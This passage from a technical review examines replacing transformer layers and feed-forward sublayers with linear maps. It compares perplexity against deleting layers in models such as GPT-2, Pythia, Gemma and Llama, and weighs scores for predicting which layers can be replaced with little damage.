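When each treatment is applied to its own best set of layers, linear maps give 17% to 67% lower perplexity than copying. This is the strongest evidence that the maps capture something useful that copying does not, though they still perform much worse than the original layers.

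In both Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-14B, replacing the best set of eight layers to delete with linear maps gave worse perplexity than simply deleting them. Removing these layers leaves several separate gaps. The method fits each map as if the rest of the model were intact, so maps after the first gap receive inputs that differ from those used to fit them.

The best set also depends on whether the layers are deleted or replaced with linear maps. Deleting two nearby groups usually does more damage than the two separate deletions added together, so the best sets for deletion are spread out. Su and colleagues found that this extra damage remained when they replaced each deleted group with its average update, so the loss of that constant does not explain it. For linear maps, the best set is one continuous run of layers, or a run plus a short second one, because a single matrix can compensate for the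 joint effect of neighbouring layers.

### Linear feed-forward sublayers

Balogh replaced feed-forward sublayers one at a time in GPT-2 and Pythia models, keeping the skip connection each time. The table shows which replacements degraded performance least and most among the layers tested, with layers numbered from 0.

| Model | Smallest rise in perplexity | Largest rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
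| GPT-2 Medium | 1.6% (layer 8) | 12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.38% (layer 5) | 3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% (layer 5) | 117.9% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% (layer 12) | 28.6% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% (layer 6) | 31.7% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% (layer 10) | 513.2% (layer 0) |

Balogh concludes that most feed-forward computation is nearly linear, but did not test deleting layers. The layers that a linear map can replace with little harm could therefore just be layers with small updates, a possibility Balogh mentions. Balogh also fitted the maps on only 10,000 tokens. For Pythia-2.8B, whose vectors have 2,560 numbers, overfitting alone could raise the unexplained share on new text by about a third.

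Replacement also raises the loss much more for some tokens than for others, which the average doesn't show. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the linear map raised the loss by a median of only 0.003, but by at least 0.45 for the worst 5% of tokens. Balogh therefore trained gates, small classifiers that choose between the linear map and the original sublayer for each token. The gates sent about 40% of tokens to the linear maps on average, and perplexity fell slightly in 4 of 23 layers. These gains may be due to chance, because the largest was 0.10% and Balogh kept the best of several gates per layer. A gate that chose between the original sublayer and no update would show whether the linear maps were necessary.

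Balogh then replaced the feed-forward sublayers in layers 10 to 13 together with linear maps, which raised perplexity by 17.9%. Retraining on Wikipedia text brought perplexity to 10.2% below the original model's, and further training brought it to 13.5% below. But ordinary fine-tuning of the unmodified model lowered perplexity by 14.8%, so the improvement came from training, and the linear maps slightly reduced it.

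A version with learned gates improved by 17.3%. Balogh's conclusion that the nonlinear sublayers were harmful does not follow from this, because the gated model still contains them and mixes their output with that of the linear maps. The gated model also has extra parameters and a second phase of training, either of which could explain its small advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. On LAMBADA, a test of passages from fiction, its perplexity was 19.7% worse than the original model's. Balogh attributes this to specialisation on Wikipedia text, but gives no LAMBADA result for the fine-tuned control.

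### Predicting the damage

The full-map score is the better guide to whether a layer can be replaced with a linear map without much harm, while the update score is the better guide to whether a linear map will work better than deleting the layer. Neither score is reliable by itself. Whipp found cases where replacing a sublayer with a better linear fit did much more damage.

Both scores treat an error of a given size as equally harmful in every direction, but later layers may depend strongly on some directions and hardly at all on others. Su and colleagues therefore weighted the fit error by the gradient of the loss, which measures how much a small change in each coordinate would affect the model's predictions. With δₜ for the fit error at token t and gₜ for the gradient there, their score is

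Σ (gₜ · δₜ)²

They compared the scores for runs of layers of equal length with the actual damage after replacement. The run with the lowest gradient-weighted error was within 5% of the best choice at 19 of 22 lengths, while the run chosen by cosine distance between input and output was that close at only 2. The unweighted fit error, which is the numerator in both the full-map and update scores, ranked runs inconsistently across models.

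The weighted score assumes small errors and a single run of layers. When Su and colleagues removed 12 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, choosing the run by this score gave a perplexity of 95.9, while a search that tested each candidate in the repaired model gave 34.4.

Scores computed on the intact model also don't measure how errors combine. Yom Din and colleagues chose which blocks to skip by multiplying the R² values of the maps that would replace them. This worked well for the first half of the layers, but other schemes did better in the second half. Erdogan and colleagues recomputed their bound after each replacement, which should account for the changed inputs. Recomputing lowered accuracy from 68.3 to 63.6 when 12 attention sublayers in Mistral-7B were replaced, partly because the updated ranking selected earlier layers.

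Which layers are safest to replace also depends on what the model will be used for. Su and colleagues tested two ways of choosing 8 layers to remove from Llama-3.1-8B, adding linear maps in both cases. When they chose layers to keep perplexity low on Wikipedia text, perplexity was 22.6, but accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 68.4% to 27.0%, close to guessing. When they chose the layers whose outputs most resembled their inputs, perplexity was worse, at 39.4, but the model still scored 67.1% on MMLU.
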